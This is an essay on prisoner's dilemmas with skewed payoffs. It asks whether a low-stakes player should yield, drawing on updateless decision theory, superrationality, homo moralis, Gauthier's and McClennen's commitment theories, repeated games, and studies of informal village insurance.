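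A critic in the discussion objected that the agent has no evidence of dilemmas skewed the other way. The critic also thought that contract law already solves the vast majority of prisoner's dilemmas, and that a case where no contract is possible is too contrived to matter. The commenter answered that such cases have real-world counterparts, and that a theory is interesting precisely because it reaches the right result without contracts.

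The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. Omega examines the person's policy and pays accordingly, but in the dilemma the reward for yielding depends on what the other player would have done in a game that never takes place. The low-stakes player therefore needs to believe that its own choice is tied to the other player's hypothetical choice. Two copies of the same program have such a tie, provided they know they are copies, but two strangers may not.

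A weak tie can be enough. Suppose that following the yielding rule instead of always defecting raises the probability that a player's partner yields by d. The player gives up 1 with the low stakes and gains 80 × d on average with the high stakes, so the yielding rule is better when d is greater than 1/80, or 1.25 percentage points. If there is no tie, d is zero and the player should defect.

### When no coin decided the roles

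In many lopsided dilemmas, a coin flip doesn't decide who will have more to lose, and the roles may follow from facts that a clever enough player could have worked out in advance. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* gives an extreme case in which the deciding fact is a digit of pi.

Omega tells a paperclip maximizer that the millionth digit is odd. Because of this, Omega has given it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a staple maximizer would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple maximizer now asks for control, arguing that before either knew the digit, each would have agreed to hand control to the other. If they had thought odd and even equally likely, the paperclip maximizer would have expected ten billion times as many paperclips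 with that deal as without it.

But the digit couldn't have been even. With a coin, the low-stakes player gives something up for the sake of a world that might have existed, whereas the paperclip maximizer would be giving up its universe for a world that contradicts arithmetic. One reader concluded that there is no puzzle, because the larger prize was available only while neither side knew who had won. After that, the loser has nothing to offer, and an informed winner will keep what it has. Another reader thought the paperclip maximizer should hand over control anyway, for a reason unrelated to pi. If there are a great many universes with games like this, the roles are reversed in about half of them, and staple maximizers there may be making paperclips.

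That reply resembles an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats it as a bargaining problem between agents who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. The agents may be too far apart to affect each other, but if they reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too, and all of them can gain. In a skewed dilemma, this argument makes yielding easier to justify in one respect, because someone elsewhere does return the favour, even though the player who yields never sees it. But the argument works only if the universe is large enough to contain the other games.

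### Choosing alike when the choices differ

Hofstadter's superrationality, published in 1983, relies on a similar tie between the players. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) sets out the reasoning. If the answer to a problem follows from logic, every ideal reasoner who faces that problem will reach it. In a symmetric game, both players will therefore do the same thing, so they need only compare the outcomes in which their choices match. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this leads them to cooperate. Their choices match without telepathy because both players apply the same logic to the same assumptions.

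In a lopsided dilemma, the two players start from different assumptions, because one has a great deal at stake and the other very little. The same logic can give different answers to different questions, so neither player can predict the other's choice just from knowing that both are perfectly logical. And if they did choose alike, they would both cooperate, whereas yielding requires one to cooperate and the other to defect.

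The players can get around this by choosing a policy that covers both roles. There are four such policies, and the table shows what each player can expect before the toss if both adopt the same one.

| With the high stakes | With the low stakes | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 31.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 10.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 2 |

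Now both players face the same question, and Hofstadter's argument leads to the yielding rule. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) make the general point that if all players are equally likely to end up in any given situation, the game of choosing plans in advance is completely symmetric, however unequal the situations are. Their examples include writing laws and programming household robots.

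Symmetry doesn't make the shared plan stable, though. For games in which everyone receives the same payoff, Emmons and colleagues prove that if players can't improve a shared strategy by all changing it slightly in the same way, no player can gain by abandoning it alone. Their proof doesn't cover the coin-toss example, where a player who abandons the yielding rule and always defects gets 50.5 instead of 50.

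The players also have to be interchangeable, as they are in the coin-toss example, where each role has the same payoffs whoever holds it. A human and a paperclip maximizer are not interchangeable even before a coin is tossed, so they would still have to settle on a weight μ. If only a narrow range of weights led to yielding, two perfect reasoners might have no way to arrive at the same weight.

### Programs that needed equal payoffs

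In 2010, contributors to the online forum LessWrong ran into the same difficulty when they tried to turn these ideas into working programs. They were designing agents that prove theorems about themselves and their opponents. One such agent cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma if it could prove that its opponent would make the same choice. Two such agents could cooperate without communicating. The designer then admitted that the approach seemed to fail when the payoffs were slightly unequal and the agents were supposed to maximize their own utility.

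Such an agent has trouble proving what it will choose, because it must first know that it won't later find a proof that some other action leads to a better outcome. To know this, it would have to assume that its own proof system is free of contradictions, which a consistent system of this kind can't prove about itself. Another contributor suggested a way around this for games with two actions, in which the agent acts as soon as it proves that one action leads to a better outcome than the other. The designer thought this would probably work but doubted that it would lead to a general solution.

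A third contributor proposed agents that stick to a default action unless they can prove that the other action is better, but he then lost confidence in the idea. He couldn't show that two such agents would ever reach the best outcome for both if it required one to leave its default while the other kept to its own. Yielding requires this when both agents defect by default, because one has to switch to cooperating while the other keeps defecting.

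The designer thought that people were confusing the problem of enforcing an agreed outcome, which a proof can solve, with the problem of deciding which outcome is fair, which it can't. He said the forum's methods handled symmetric games and games in which players can transfer payoffs to each other, but that the rest remained open. He argued that any program that could maximize its payoff in every game would also solve every bargaining problem by playing against itself, and he doubted that such a program existed. A commenter told him that Nash had published a unique solution for two-person games with threats in 1953. The designer conceded the point, but couldn't turn Nash's solution into a program that maximizes its own utility.

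In the coin-toss example, this problem is much easier if the players choose policies before the toss, because they are interchangeable at that point and have no reason to argue over who should get more.

### Superrationality extended to unequal games

Fourny developed a version of superrationality that doesn't rely on symmetry. It assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still have been true if either had chosen differently. A player who considers switching therefore can't assume that the other's choice would stay the same.

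To find the solution, the players work out the highest payoff that each can guarantee by choosing one action, whatever the other does. They cross out every outcome that gives either player less than this. Then they work out the guarantees again using only the remaining outcomes, and repeat the process. Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives and that, if one does, no other outcome in the table is better for one player without being worse for the other. Some games have no surviving outcome, but about 9 million of the 12 million games Fourny tried with three actions per player had one.

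Once the roles in the coin-toss example are fixed, defecting guarantees the high-stakes player 20 and the low-stakes player 1. The first round eliminates both one-sided outcomes, including yielding, because the lone cooperator gets 0 in each. The next round eliminates mutual defection, which gives the players only 20 and 1, and leaves mutual cooperation, which gives them 60 and 3.

Raising the stakes wouldn't change this, because Fourny's method uses only the order of each player's payoffs. Comparing 1 with 1,000 gives the same result as comparing 1 with 2. The method makes superrationality work in an unequal game, but the players' expected payoff before the toss is 31.5.

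They do better if they apply the same method to the four policies instead, which make sixteen possible pairs. Always defecting guarantees 10.5, and only seven pairs give both players at least that much. In the second round the guarantee rises to 30.5, which leaves two pairs, one in which both players always cooperate and one in which both follow the yielding rule. The third round leaves only the yielding rule, which gives each player 50. The size of the stakes now matters because it affects the order of the expected payoffs. Hofstadter's argument and Fourny's method lead to yielding only if the players use them to choose policies rather than to choose actions after the toss.

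### Players who ask "what if everyone did this?"

Economists have another way to model players who think about shared policies. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced a type of player in 2013 that they called *homo moralis*. Such a player cares partly about its own payoff and partly about the payoff it would get if its partner used the same strategy. If the player uses strategy x and its partner uses y, its utility is

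(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where π is the player's material payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is its degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is the self-interested *homo oeconomicus* of standard theory. A player with κ = 1, or *homo kantiensis*, considers only what would happen if both players acted the same way, in the spirit of Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow.

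This makes sense only if both players can use the same strategy. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) adapts the model to unequal roles by assigning the roles at random. A strategy is then a plan for what to do in each role, and π is the average payoff over the two. The paper applies this to trade between a buyer and a seller, but the same construction works for any two-player game.

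In the trading game, the seller names an asking price, the buyer names the most they will pay, and they trade if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the asking price. Self-interested players can get stuck without trading, even when the buyer values the item at more than it costs the seller, because if the seller asks too much and the buyer's limit is too low, neither gains by changing alone. When every trade is worthwhile, even a tiny κ prevents these failures, because a player who gives some weight to what would happen if both acted alike can see that a strategy that never trades with itself is a bad one. If both players know the item's cost and value, only one of them needs a positive κ.

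The results change when some items are of such low quality that selling them wastes money and only the seller knows which they are. Self-interested players then can't sustain the best outcome, in which only the good items are traded. Players can sustain it only if κ is high enough. The skewed dilemma is like this second case, since self-interested players won't follow the yielding rule. Following the rule also requires κ to reach a certain level, but that level is low in the coin-toss example.

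Suppose the partner follows the yielding rule. A player who follows it too gets 50, both in fact and in the imagined case where both do the same, so the player's utility is 50 whatever κ is. A player who always defects gets 50.5 in fact, but would get only 10.5 if both always defected. That player's utility is

50.5(1 − κ) + 10.5κ = 50.5 − 40κ.

The two policies do equally well when κ is 1/80, and the yielding rule does better at any higher κ. The other two policies do worse at every κ. In general, the yielding rule is better when κ is greater than the low-stakes player's loss from yielding to a defector (here 1) divided by the high-stakes player's gain from it (here 80).

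The same fraction came up for a player who cares about the other's payoff and for one whose choice is tied to its partner's. All three players compare a certain loss of 1 with a gain of 80 that counts only in part, because it goes to someone else, depends on an uncertain tie, or is only imagined. But altruism and morality don't always need to be equally strong to have the same effect. In Rivero-Wildemauwe's trading games, when every trade is worthwhile, a fairly high degree of altruism is needed to match the effect of a very small degree of morality.

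A *homo moralis* also differs from an updateless agent in how it treats a partner who would never yield in return. Against someone who always defects, following the yielding rule gives a utility of 10 + 40κ and always defecting gives 10.5, so the player yields if κ is above 1/80, the same threshold as before. An updateless agent has no reason to yield to such a partner, because the partner would have defected whichever way the coin fell. A paperclip maximizer with a κ of zero can follow this arithmetic and still have no reason to care what would happen if both players did the same.

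## The case against yielding once the roles are known

The argument against yielding applies once the coin has landed and the low-stakes player knows its role. That player will never meet the other player again and has made no binding commitment. Defecting gets it 4 instead of 3 if the high-stakes player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the high-stakes player defects. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* goes through the same two cases for the even game. The low-stakes player can't causally affect the other player's choice or the coin flip, so under causal decision theory it should defect.

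The case against yielding is stronger in a lopsided dilemma than in an even one, where players who reason alike can hope to cooperate. A player who yields expects the other to defect, leaving it with 0, the lowest of its four payoffs. No link between the two players' actual choices, however close, can make that payoff attractive. Only a game that never took place, one skewed the other way, could do that. A critic in the discussion of *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix* saw no evidence of such games and called yielding irrational.

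A causal decision theorist can still sign a binding agreement before the toss. If the agreement takes effect only when both players sign, signing causes the other player to yield in the games where yielding matters most. Signing raises each player's expected payoff from 10.5 to 50, so each should be willing to give up as much as 39.5 for the chance to sign.

### Signing, keeping and acting as if

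Arguments about yielding often run together three claims:

- It is rational to make a binding commitment before the toss.
- It is rational to keep a commitment that one could break.
- It is rational to act as if one had made a commitment when one never did.

Before the roles are known, a player expects 50 if it signs the commitment and 10.5 if it doesn't. Once it knows it is the one who would yield, it gets 0 by yielding and 1 by refusing, whether or not it promised to yield. A causal decision theorist can therefore sign gladly and still refuse to yield when nothing binds it.

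The commenter who proposed precommitting to yield also thought that updateless players wouldn't need the commitment. The critic replied that players in a prisoner's dilemma can't credibly precommit. But this doesn't show that precommitting is irrational. If the critic is right, players still have to decide what to do without that option.

Many people dislike breaking promises, but the payoffs should already reflect that dislike, so it isn't an extra reason to yield. If breaking a promise would lower the low-stakes player's payoff by more than 1 unit, that player isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. The dislike also wouldn't motivate a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't mind breaking promises, or a player who never made one.

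### A bargain from more ignorant days

A commenter with the username Perplexed raised a similar challenge to Stuart Armstrong, reading him as advising players to choose the weight μ before the coin toss and stick to it whatever they learned later. Armstrong answered that he hadn't assumed this consistency. Any rule that is Pareto-optimal before the game is drawn requires it.

Perplexed found the result obvious but "philosophically suspect". Travellers get farthest by going in a straight line, but they may learn on the way that they no longer want to go where it leads. In defence of consistency, Perplexed argued that consistent players can still use new information to improve their tactics, and can't revise only their notion of fairness. But people created fairness so that agents with different aims could cooperate, and Perplexed asked why players shouldn't strike a different bargain if new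 information suggests one. Otherwise, a player may have no reason to cooperate except a promise from its "younger and more ignorant days".

Armstrong's answer does prove that players who want the best possible prospects before the toss can't also plan to strike a new bargain after it. As he told another commenter, players lose utility every time they change μ. If choosing a new μ after the toss led them back to mutual cooperation, each would expect 31.5 beforehand instead of 50.

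But after the toss, the low-stakes player no longer faces those prospects. It will get 0 if the players keep the old weight and 3 if they change it to favour mutual cooperation. Armstrong's answer assumes that the players should still judge the rule by their prospects before the toss, and that someone will enforce their agreement. Perplexed knew that cooperative game theory assumes enforcement, but was puzzled about why agents would bind themselves to something that might look foolish later.

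A binding agreement solves the puzzle, because each player accepts an even chance of losing 1 in return for an even chance of gaining 80. Perplexed compared such promises to IOUs or, because they are conditional, to lottery tickets. In the coin-toss example, each player gives the other a ticket that the issuer must honor if the holder gets the high stakes. The ticket is worth an average of 40 to the holder and lowers the issuer's expected payoff by 0.5. The issuer of a winning ticket can't fairly complain that the draw has brought new information, because both players knew it would. But if the issuer can refuse to honor the ticket, it may be worth nothing.

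### Efficient before the toss, unacceptable after it

In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six concepts of efficiency for economies in which people have private information. The concepts differ partly in when they apply. A rule is ex ante efficient if it is Pareto-optimal before anyone learns their private information, interim efficient if it is Pareto-optimal once people know their own information but not everyone else's, and ex post efficient if it is Pareto-optimal once all the information is known.

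At each of these three stages, economists can either ignore people's incentives to misreport what they know or take them into account, which gives six concepts of efficiency. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) calls the first approach "classical" efficiency and the second "incentive" efficiency.

In the coin-toss example, a player who knows its own role also knows the other's, so the interim and ex post stages are the same. Suppose instead that each player's stakes depend on a separate coin. Under a binding rule, a low-stakes player yields to a high-stakes one, and players with equal stakes both cooperate. A low-stakes player who doesn't yet know the other's stakes has an even chance of getting 0 or 3, an average of 1.5. This is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so it would accept the rule. Once it learns that the other player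 has high stakes, it knows it would get 0 and would refuse.

This version also gives low-stakes players an incentive to lie if players have to report their own stakes. An honest low-stakes player gets 3 or 0, depending on the other's stakes. By claiming to have high stakes, it would get 4 or 3.

With a single coin and publicly known roles, nobody can lie about the stakes, but the low-stakes player still objects to yielding.

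| | Each player before the toss | High-stakes player after it | Low-stakes player after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 10.5 | 20 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 31.5 | 60 | 3 |
| Both follow the yielding rule | 50 | 100 | 0 |

The yielding rule is efficient before the toss because no other rule gives both players more than 50. It is also efficient after the toss, since any other outcome would give the high-stakes player less than 100. The low-stakes player still objects because it would get 1 by refusing and 0 by yielding. Economists say such a rule violates the interim participation constraint, meaning that someone who has learned their situation would rather not take part.

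The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a method of funding public goods that has the same flaw. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet devised a system of payments that gives people a reason to report truthfully how much they value a project. The result is fully efficient, but some people would rather opt out once they know what the project is worth to them, so the method works only if participation is compulsory.

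George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a public project needs unanimous consent, the chance of funding it approaches zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests that this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed open fields much earlier than French villages, where such projects required unanimity.

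Agreeing after people know their situation isn't always so limiting. According to *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985), at least one set of bargaining rules lets people achieve the same incentive-efficient results whether they commit before or after learning their private information. But Crawford was concerned with information that leaks out during negotiation. In the coin-toss example, both players already know everything relevant, and the low-stakes player refuses because it knows its role.

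Suppose instead that the players signed a binding agreement before the toss. Could they take up Perplexed's suggestion and replace it? Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if the people it governs would not unanimously reject it. They found that even an incentive-efficient rule can fail to be durable. Neeman and Pavlov (2010), in *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design*, explain that people may reveal private information to each other and then agree on something else.

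Neeman and Pavlov point out that when everyone knows the situation, people can't renegotiate an efficient rule by unanimous consent, because any change would hurt someone, who would block it. The high-stakes player would therefore veto a switch from yielding to mutual cooperation, which would cut its payoff from 100 to 60. The yielding rule survives any vote that requires both players to agree, but this doesn't protect the rule if the low-stakes player can defect without the other's consent.

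### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that keeping such bargains is rational even for people who care only about their own payoffs. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted straightforward maximizers, who always choose the act that is best for them at the time, with constrained maximizers, who are willing to do their part in a joint plan even when defecting would benefit them more. Constrained maximizers do their part only if they expect the others to do theirs and expect to gain more from the plan than if everyone acted separately.

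If people can recognize each other's dispositions well enough, constrained maximizers do better because they can make agreements that others wouldn't trust a straightforward maximizer to keep. In the coin-toss example, two constrained maximizers would each expect 50, and two straightforward maximizers would each expect 10.5. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose the more profitable disposition and that acting on a rational disposition is rational.

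Gauthier also considered a constrained maximizer that joins a venture with good prospects and then, through bad luck, has to do something that leaves it worse off than if it had never joined. He thought it should still comply, because joining had offered a higher expected payoff than staying out. A low-stakes player who signed before the toss is in the same position.

Gauthier's theory supports keeping a promise to yield, but it gives little support to a low-stakes player yielding as if they had made that promise. If the players meet after the roles are fixed, the low-stakes player gets 0 by yielding and 1 from mutual defection. A constrained maximizer in that role wouldn't agree to yield, though it would accept mutual cooperation and get 3. With two players, Gauthier's principle for dividing gains matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which would give the high-stakes player about 63.5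 and the low-stakes player about 2.7.

### McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar view by asking how one person should carry out a plan over time. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he distinguished three kinds of people. Myopic choosers adopt the plan that looks best now and drop it when they later prefer something else. Sophisticated choosers predict which plans they would abandon, and avoid those plans or make sure they can't give in to temptation, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Resolute choosers adopt the best plan and stick to it because they have resolved to do so.

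Suppose a notary will bind the players in the coin-toss example for a fee of 5 each. Two myopic players don't pay because they both mean to yield, but neither yields when the time comes, so each has an expected payoff of only 10.5. Two sophisticated players pay and have an expected payoff of 45 each. Two resolute players who know they can rely on each other expect the full 50. McClennen saw this as a practical argument for resolution, which brings the benefits of binding oneself without the cost.

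Resolute choice conflicts with the principle that people should evaluate their remaining options as if the decision began now, whatever they had planned. McClennen called this principle separability. A low-stakes player who accepts it compares 0 for yielding with 1 for defecting, and defects. Such a player sees no reason to yield just because planning to yield was a good idea. McClennen rejected separability because he thought an existing plan could affect what was rational to do next.

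McClennen's case is easiest to accept when the person who keeps the resolution also enjoys some of the benefit. People who resolve to save for retirement spend less now but have the money later. The low-stakes player gets nothing later, because it made its resolution in return for a chance at the high stakes and has already lost the toss.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave an example of a useful disposition that leads to irrational acts. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber can no longer influence him with threats and has less to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit argued that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

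Similarly, suppose that before the toss, each player in the coin-toss example could take a pill that would make them follow the yielding rule. If each took it on condition that the other did, they would both gain 39.5 on average. But when the low-stakes player yielded, that player would still give up 1 and get nothing in return.

Gauthier's defenders can reply that constrained maximizers haven't lost their reason, since they understand what they are doing and can explain why they adopted the disposition. A theory of rationality also seems strange if it implies that adopting a disposition is rational but acting on it is irrational. Parfit accepted this consequence. He thought a theory could be correct even if people would do worse by always trying to follow it.

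Causal decision theorists answer similarly when told that players who yield do better on average. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper noted that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to act irrationally, those people will do well. The players who yield average 50 because their partners yield to them, and either player could expect 50.5 by always defecting.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, casts doubt on whether an unbound player can even sincerely resolve to yield. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The person will have the money before it is time to drink and can keep it without drinking. Kavka argued that someone who understands the offer can't easily form the intention, because they know they will have no reason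 to carry it out. Likewise, a low-stakes player who expects to have no reason to yield may be unable to promise sincerely that it will.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier adopted a stricter test that bears directly on this problem. He argued that people should continue with a plan only if they can still expect to do better than if they had never adopted it. By this test, someone who wins Kavka's million should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But someone whose threat has failed to deter an opponent shouldn't carry it out if doing so would leave them worse off than never having made it. Gauthier had defended carrying out such threats in 1984.

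The low-stakes player is more like the person with the failed threat. It gets 0 if it keeps the agreement, but would have gotten 1 from mutual defection if it had never signed. Under the account in *Morals by Agreement*, it should yield, but yielding fails the test Gauthier proposed eight years later. The skewed dilemma is therefore a harder case for defenders of promise-keeping than the toxin puzzle, in which people who carry out the plan are still better off than if they had never made it.

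### What would make the promise worth keeping

In some games, players can follow the result of a coin toss without binding themselves. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* adapts an example from the economist Robert Aumann, in which two players can get 5 and 1, 1 and 5, 4 each, or nothing. They can't rely on getting 4 each, because either player could get 5 by switching actions. But they can toss a coin to decide who gets 5 and who gets 1. The loser would get 0 by switching alone, and so has a reason to go along with the result. Each player gets 3 on average. A mediator who randomly selects an outcome and privately tells each player only what to do can raise this to 3.33.

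In the skewed dilemma, a coin or mediator cannot get both players to follow any plan except mutual defection unless they have some outside reason to comply. Whatever the recommendation, the low-stakes player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and the high-stakes player also does better by defecting.

That outside reason wouldn't have to be large. The high-stakes player already wants to do what the yielding rule requires, so only the low-stakes player needs an incentive. A penalty of more than 1 for defecting with the low stakes would be enough, and if both players expected it to apply, neither would ever incur it.

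The players would still have to believe that they wouldn't cancel the penalty afterwards. Neeman and Pavlov note that two players can't rely on a punishment that hurts them both, because they would renegotiate to avoid it. A fine paid to the other player doesn't have this problem, since the recipient has no reason to give it up. Without a court to collect the fine, the penalty could be the loss of something the other player controls, such as favours in future games.

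## The case for yielding only within lasting relationships

Two players who expect to keep meeting can follow the yielding rule without a court or binding contract. If the low-stakes player refuses to yield now, the other can refuse later, when their roles may have switched. Economists usually explain unenforced favours by saying that a self-interested player yields because it expects to need the same favour later, and that a player with no such prospect should defect.

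### How much the future has to matter

Suppose the players in the coin-toss example play repeatedly, with a new toss each round. They follow the yielding rule until one of them breaks it, and from then on both defect in every round. The high-stakes player has no reason to break the rule, because it already gets 100 by defecting. The low-stakes player can get 1 instead of 0 by refusing to yield, but each player's average payoff then falls from 50 to 10.5 in every later round, a loss of 39.5.

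How heavily this loss counts depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A player may discount later rounds out of impatience, or because they might never take place. Losing 39.5 in every future round costs the player 39.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 39.5 × δ/(1 − δ). Yielding is worthwhile when this is at least 1:

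39.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, δ ≥ 1/40.5, or about 0.025.

A perfectly patient player should therefore yield even if, after each round, there is only a 2.5% chance of another one.

The players must not know which round will be last, though. In a known last round, the low-stakes player has no future favours to lose and defects. Both players can foresee this, so the low-stakes player has no future favours to lose in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

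The roles also have to change often enough. Suppose each player keeps its present role in the next round with probability ρ instead of one half. The low-stakes player should then yield only if

δ ≥ 1/(80 − 79ρ).

If ρ is 0.9, the required discount factor is 0.11, and if ρ is 0.99, it is 0.56. If the roles never change, no discount factor below 1 is enough, because the low-stakes player would give up 1 in every round and never get anything back.

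### When yielding is unusually expensive

Players who have done each other many cheap favours may still refuse an expensive one. Suppose that in one round in a thousand, all the payoffs are 60 times as large as usual. In such a round, the low-stakes player would get 60 by defecting against a defector and 0 by yielding. These rounds are too rare to make the relationship much more valuable. They raise the average loss from a breakdown from 39.5 per round to about 41.8. A low-stakes player in a big round should therefore yield only if

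41.8 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, that is, δ ≥ 0.59 or so.

A player with a discount factor of 0.3 would yield in 999 rounds out of a thousand and refuse in the other one.

The obstacle is what the low-stakes player has to give up. If only the high-stakes player's payoffs grew, yielding would become easier to sustain, because each player would have more to lose from a breakdown. With high-stakes payoffs ten times as large and low-stakes payoffs unchanged, a player still gives up 1 by yielding but loses 399.5 per round after a breakdown, so a discount factor of 0.0025 is enough. In the lives game, yielding leaves the paperclip maximizer with 4 fewer paperclips than mutual defection would, however many lives depend on it.

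*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) analyses the same problem among firms that keep their prices high without a formal agreement. In each period, the firms see how strong demand is and then set their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so if N firms have been sharing the profit equally, it earns about N times its usual share. The others respond by competing so hard that no firm makes a profit again.

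The gain from cheating depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on expected future demand, so cheating is profitable in a strong enough boom. The firms can prevent this by agreeing on a lower price during booms, which leaves less to gain from undercutting. In the model, once demand passes a certain level, the price falls as demand rises, and no firm ever has to carry out the punishment.

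This contradicted the common belief that price wars break out in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner conceded that one could build a model in which they do, but argued that the evidence favoured their own. They pointed to price wars during periods of high demand, among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s. They also found that cement prices tended to fall in booms, although another economist had singled out that industry as one whose cartels broke up in recessions.

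Players in a skewed dilemma could similarly protect their arrangement by agreeing that nobody has to yield in the big rounds. Both would then defect in those rounds, and the rule would continue to hold in all the others. This would lower each player's average payoff by only about 2.4 per round, but the high-stakes player in a big round would get 1,200 instead of 6,000.

Rotemberg and Saloner's result assumes that demand in one period doesn't help predict demand in the next. If booms tend to last, cheating during one also puts more future profit at risk. Likewise, a low-stakes player would have more reason to yield in a big round if it expected other big rounds to follow.

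### Help between neighbours

Economists can study such arrangements outside the laboratory in farming villages. When one household has a good harvest and its neighbour's crop fails, a sack of grain matters much more to the neighbour. The lucky household is the low-stakes player. No court will make it share, but it may need grain itself next year.

In *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, Coate and Ravallion (1993) modelled two self-interested households that face independent risks and can't make enforceable contracts, and worked out the best arrangement that both would keep to voluntarily. In their model, the same harvests lead to the same gift, whatever happened in earlier years. A household will give no more than the neighbour's future help is worth to it. This limit can be well below what full insurance would require, so an unlucky household may get only partial help.

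The households can do better if they remember past help. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, let transfers depend on what happened before, as Narayana Kocherlakota did in 1996. A household that helps its neighbour this year can then expect something back even if its own harvest never fails. This larger reward makes it willing to give more. The result looks like a loan without written records or collateral.

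In one of their examples, each household's income is halved in one season out of ten, independently of the other's. Let the normal income be 200 and the reduced income 100. Each household's utility is the logarithm of its consumption, so when one household has 200 and the other 100, the first unit transferred is worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. Under full insurance with equal shares, the richer household would transfer 50.

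Ligon and colleagues found that the households eventually insure each other fully if the discount factor is above 0.965. Below 0.855, they can't sustain any help. Between these values, they share some of the risk. At 0.95, the unlucky household gets about 47 instead of 50. It then pays back about 4 in every normal season, and about 2 in a season when both harvests fail, until one household again has a bad harvest alone. If the households could only make gifts, with no repayment, even the smallest gift would require a discount factor of about 0.917.

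These thresholds are far above the 0.025 of the coin-toss example for two reasons. The recipient gains at most twice what the giver loses, whereas in the coin-toss example the player who yields loses 1 and the other gains 80. A household also waits longer for its turn to receive, because its harvest fails while its neighbour's succeeds in only about one season in eleven.

The general rule resembles Stuart Armstrong's fixed weight μ. With enforceable promises, the ratio between an extra unit's value to one household and its value to the other would stay constant. Without enforcement, a fixed weight would sometimes require a household to give more than the relationship is worth to it. The best arrangement then changes the weight in that household's favour just enough to keep it from leaving, and holds the new weight until someone is again tempted to leave. Players do lose utility when they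 change μ, as Armstrong said, but players who can't bind themselves may have to accept some of that loss to keep the arrangement going.

Under this rule, a household can owe its neighbour so much that it has to pay even when it is the poorer of the two. In another example from Ligon and colleagues, a household with a poor harvest receives help from a neighbour with a good one. The next season, its harvest is poor again and its neighbour's is middling, yet it has to pay the neighbour. The yielding rule would never require this, because it depends only on who has more at stake now.

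The other consequence is that old debts lapse whenever a household has to be persuaded to stay, because the weight then moves to a value that depends only on the current harvests. So if the borrower in the first example is again the only one with a bad harvest, it gets the same 47 as before and owes no more than it did after the first loan. Cynthia Kinnan later tested this prediction on data from villages in Thailand, and the data didn't support it.

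If one household breaks the arrangement and the two never help each other again, both suffer, so they may be tempted to make up. Ligon and colleagues show that, in their model, a different punishment works just as well. The household that broke the arrangement returns on the worst terms it would accept, and the other gets the best terms available, so the wronged household has no reason to forgive early. Villagers who break their word may also face disapproval from their peers or a reprimand from the village council, and a large enough penalty of this kind would make full insurance possible even between impatient households.

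### Evidence from three Indian villages

*Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend, 1994) tested how well villagers insure each other. If they were fully insured, a household's consumption would rise and fall with the village's, and the household's own harvest, illnesses and spells of unemployment would make no further difference.

He used a survey of 40 households in each of three villages in southern India, Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, from 1975 to 1984. Farming there was risky. In Aurepalle, the standard deviation of profits from castor, the main cash crop, was about as large as the average profit. Neighbours also grew different crops in different soils, so their incomes didn't all move together and they could gain by sharing risks.

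Full insurance did not hold exactly, since household income had a statistically significant effect on consumption, but the effect was small. In Townsend's main estimates, an extra rupee of total income or crop profit raised consumption by a median of 0.05 rupees and at most 0.14. Profits from crafts and livestock and income from labour tended to have larger effects, with a median of 0.11 rupees and a maximum of 0.50. Illness and unemployment had little effect.

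Households without land had less protection, especially in Aurepalle. The table shows Townsend's estimates of how much a household's consumption rose with each extra rupee of income.

| Village | Landless households | Farming households |
|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Shirapur | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Kanzara | 0.12 | 0.09 |

These results don't show that neighbours' favours protected households, because Townsend deliberately measured the combined effect of everything a household might do to protect itself, including storing grain, selling bullocks, borrowing from a moneylender and asking relatives for help. A household that lived off its own stored grain after a bad harvest would look well insured even if nobody had given it anything.

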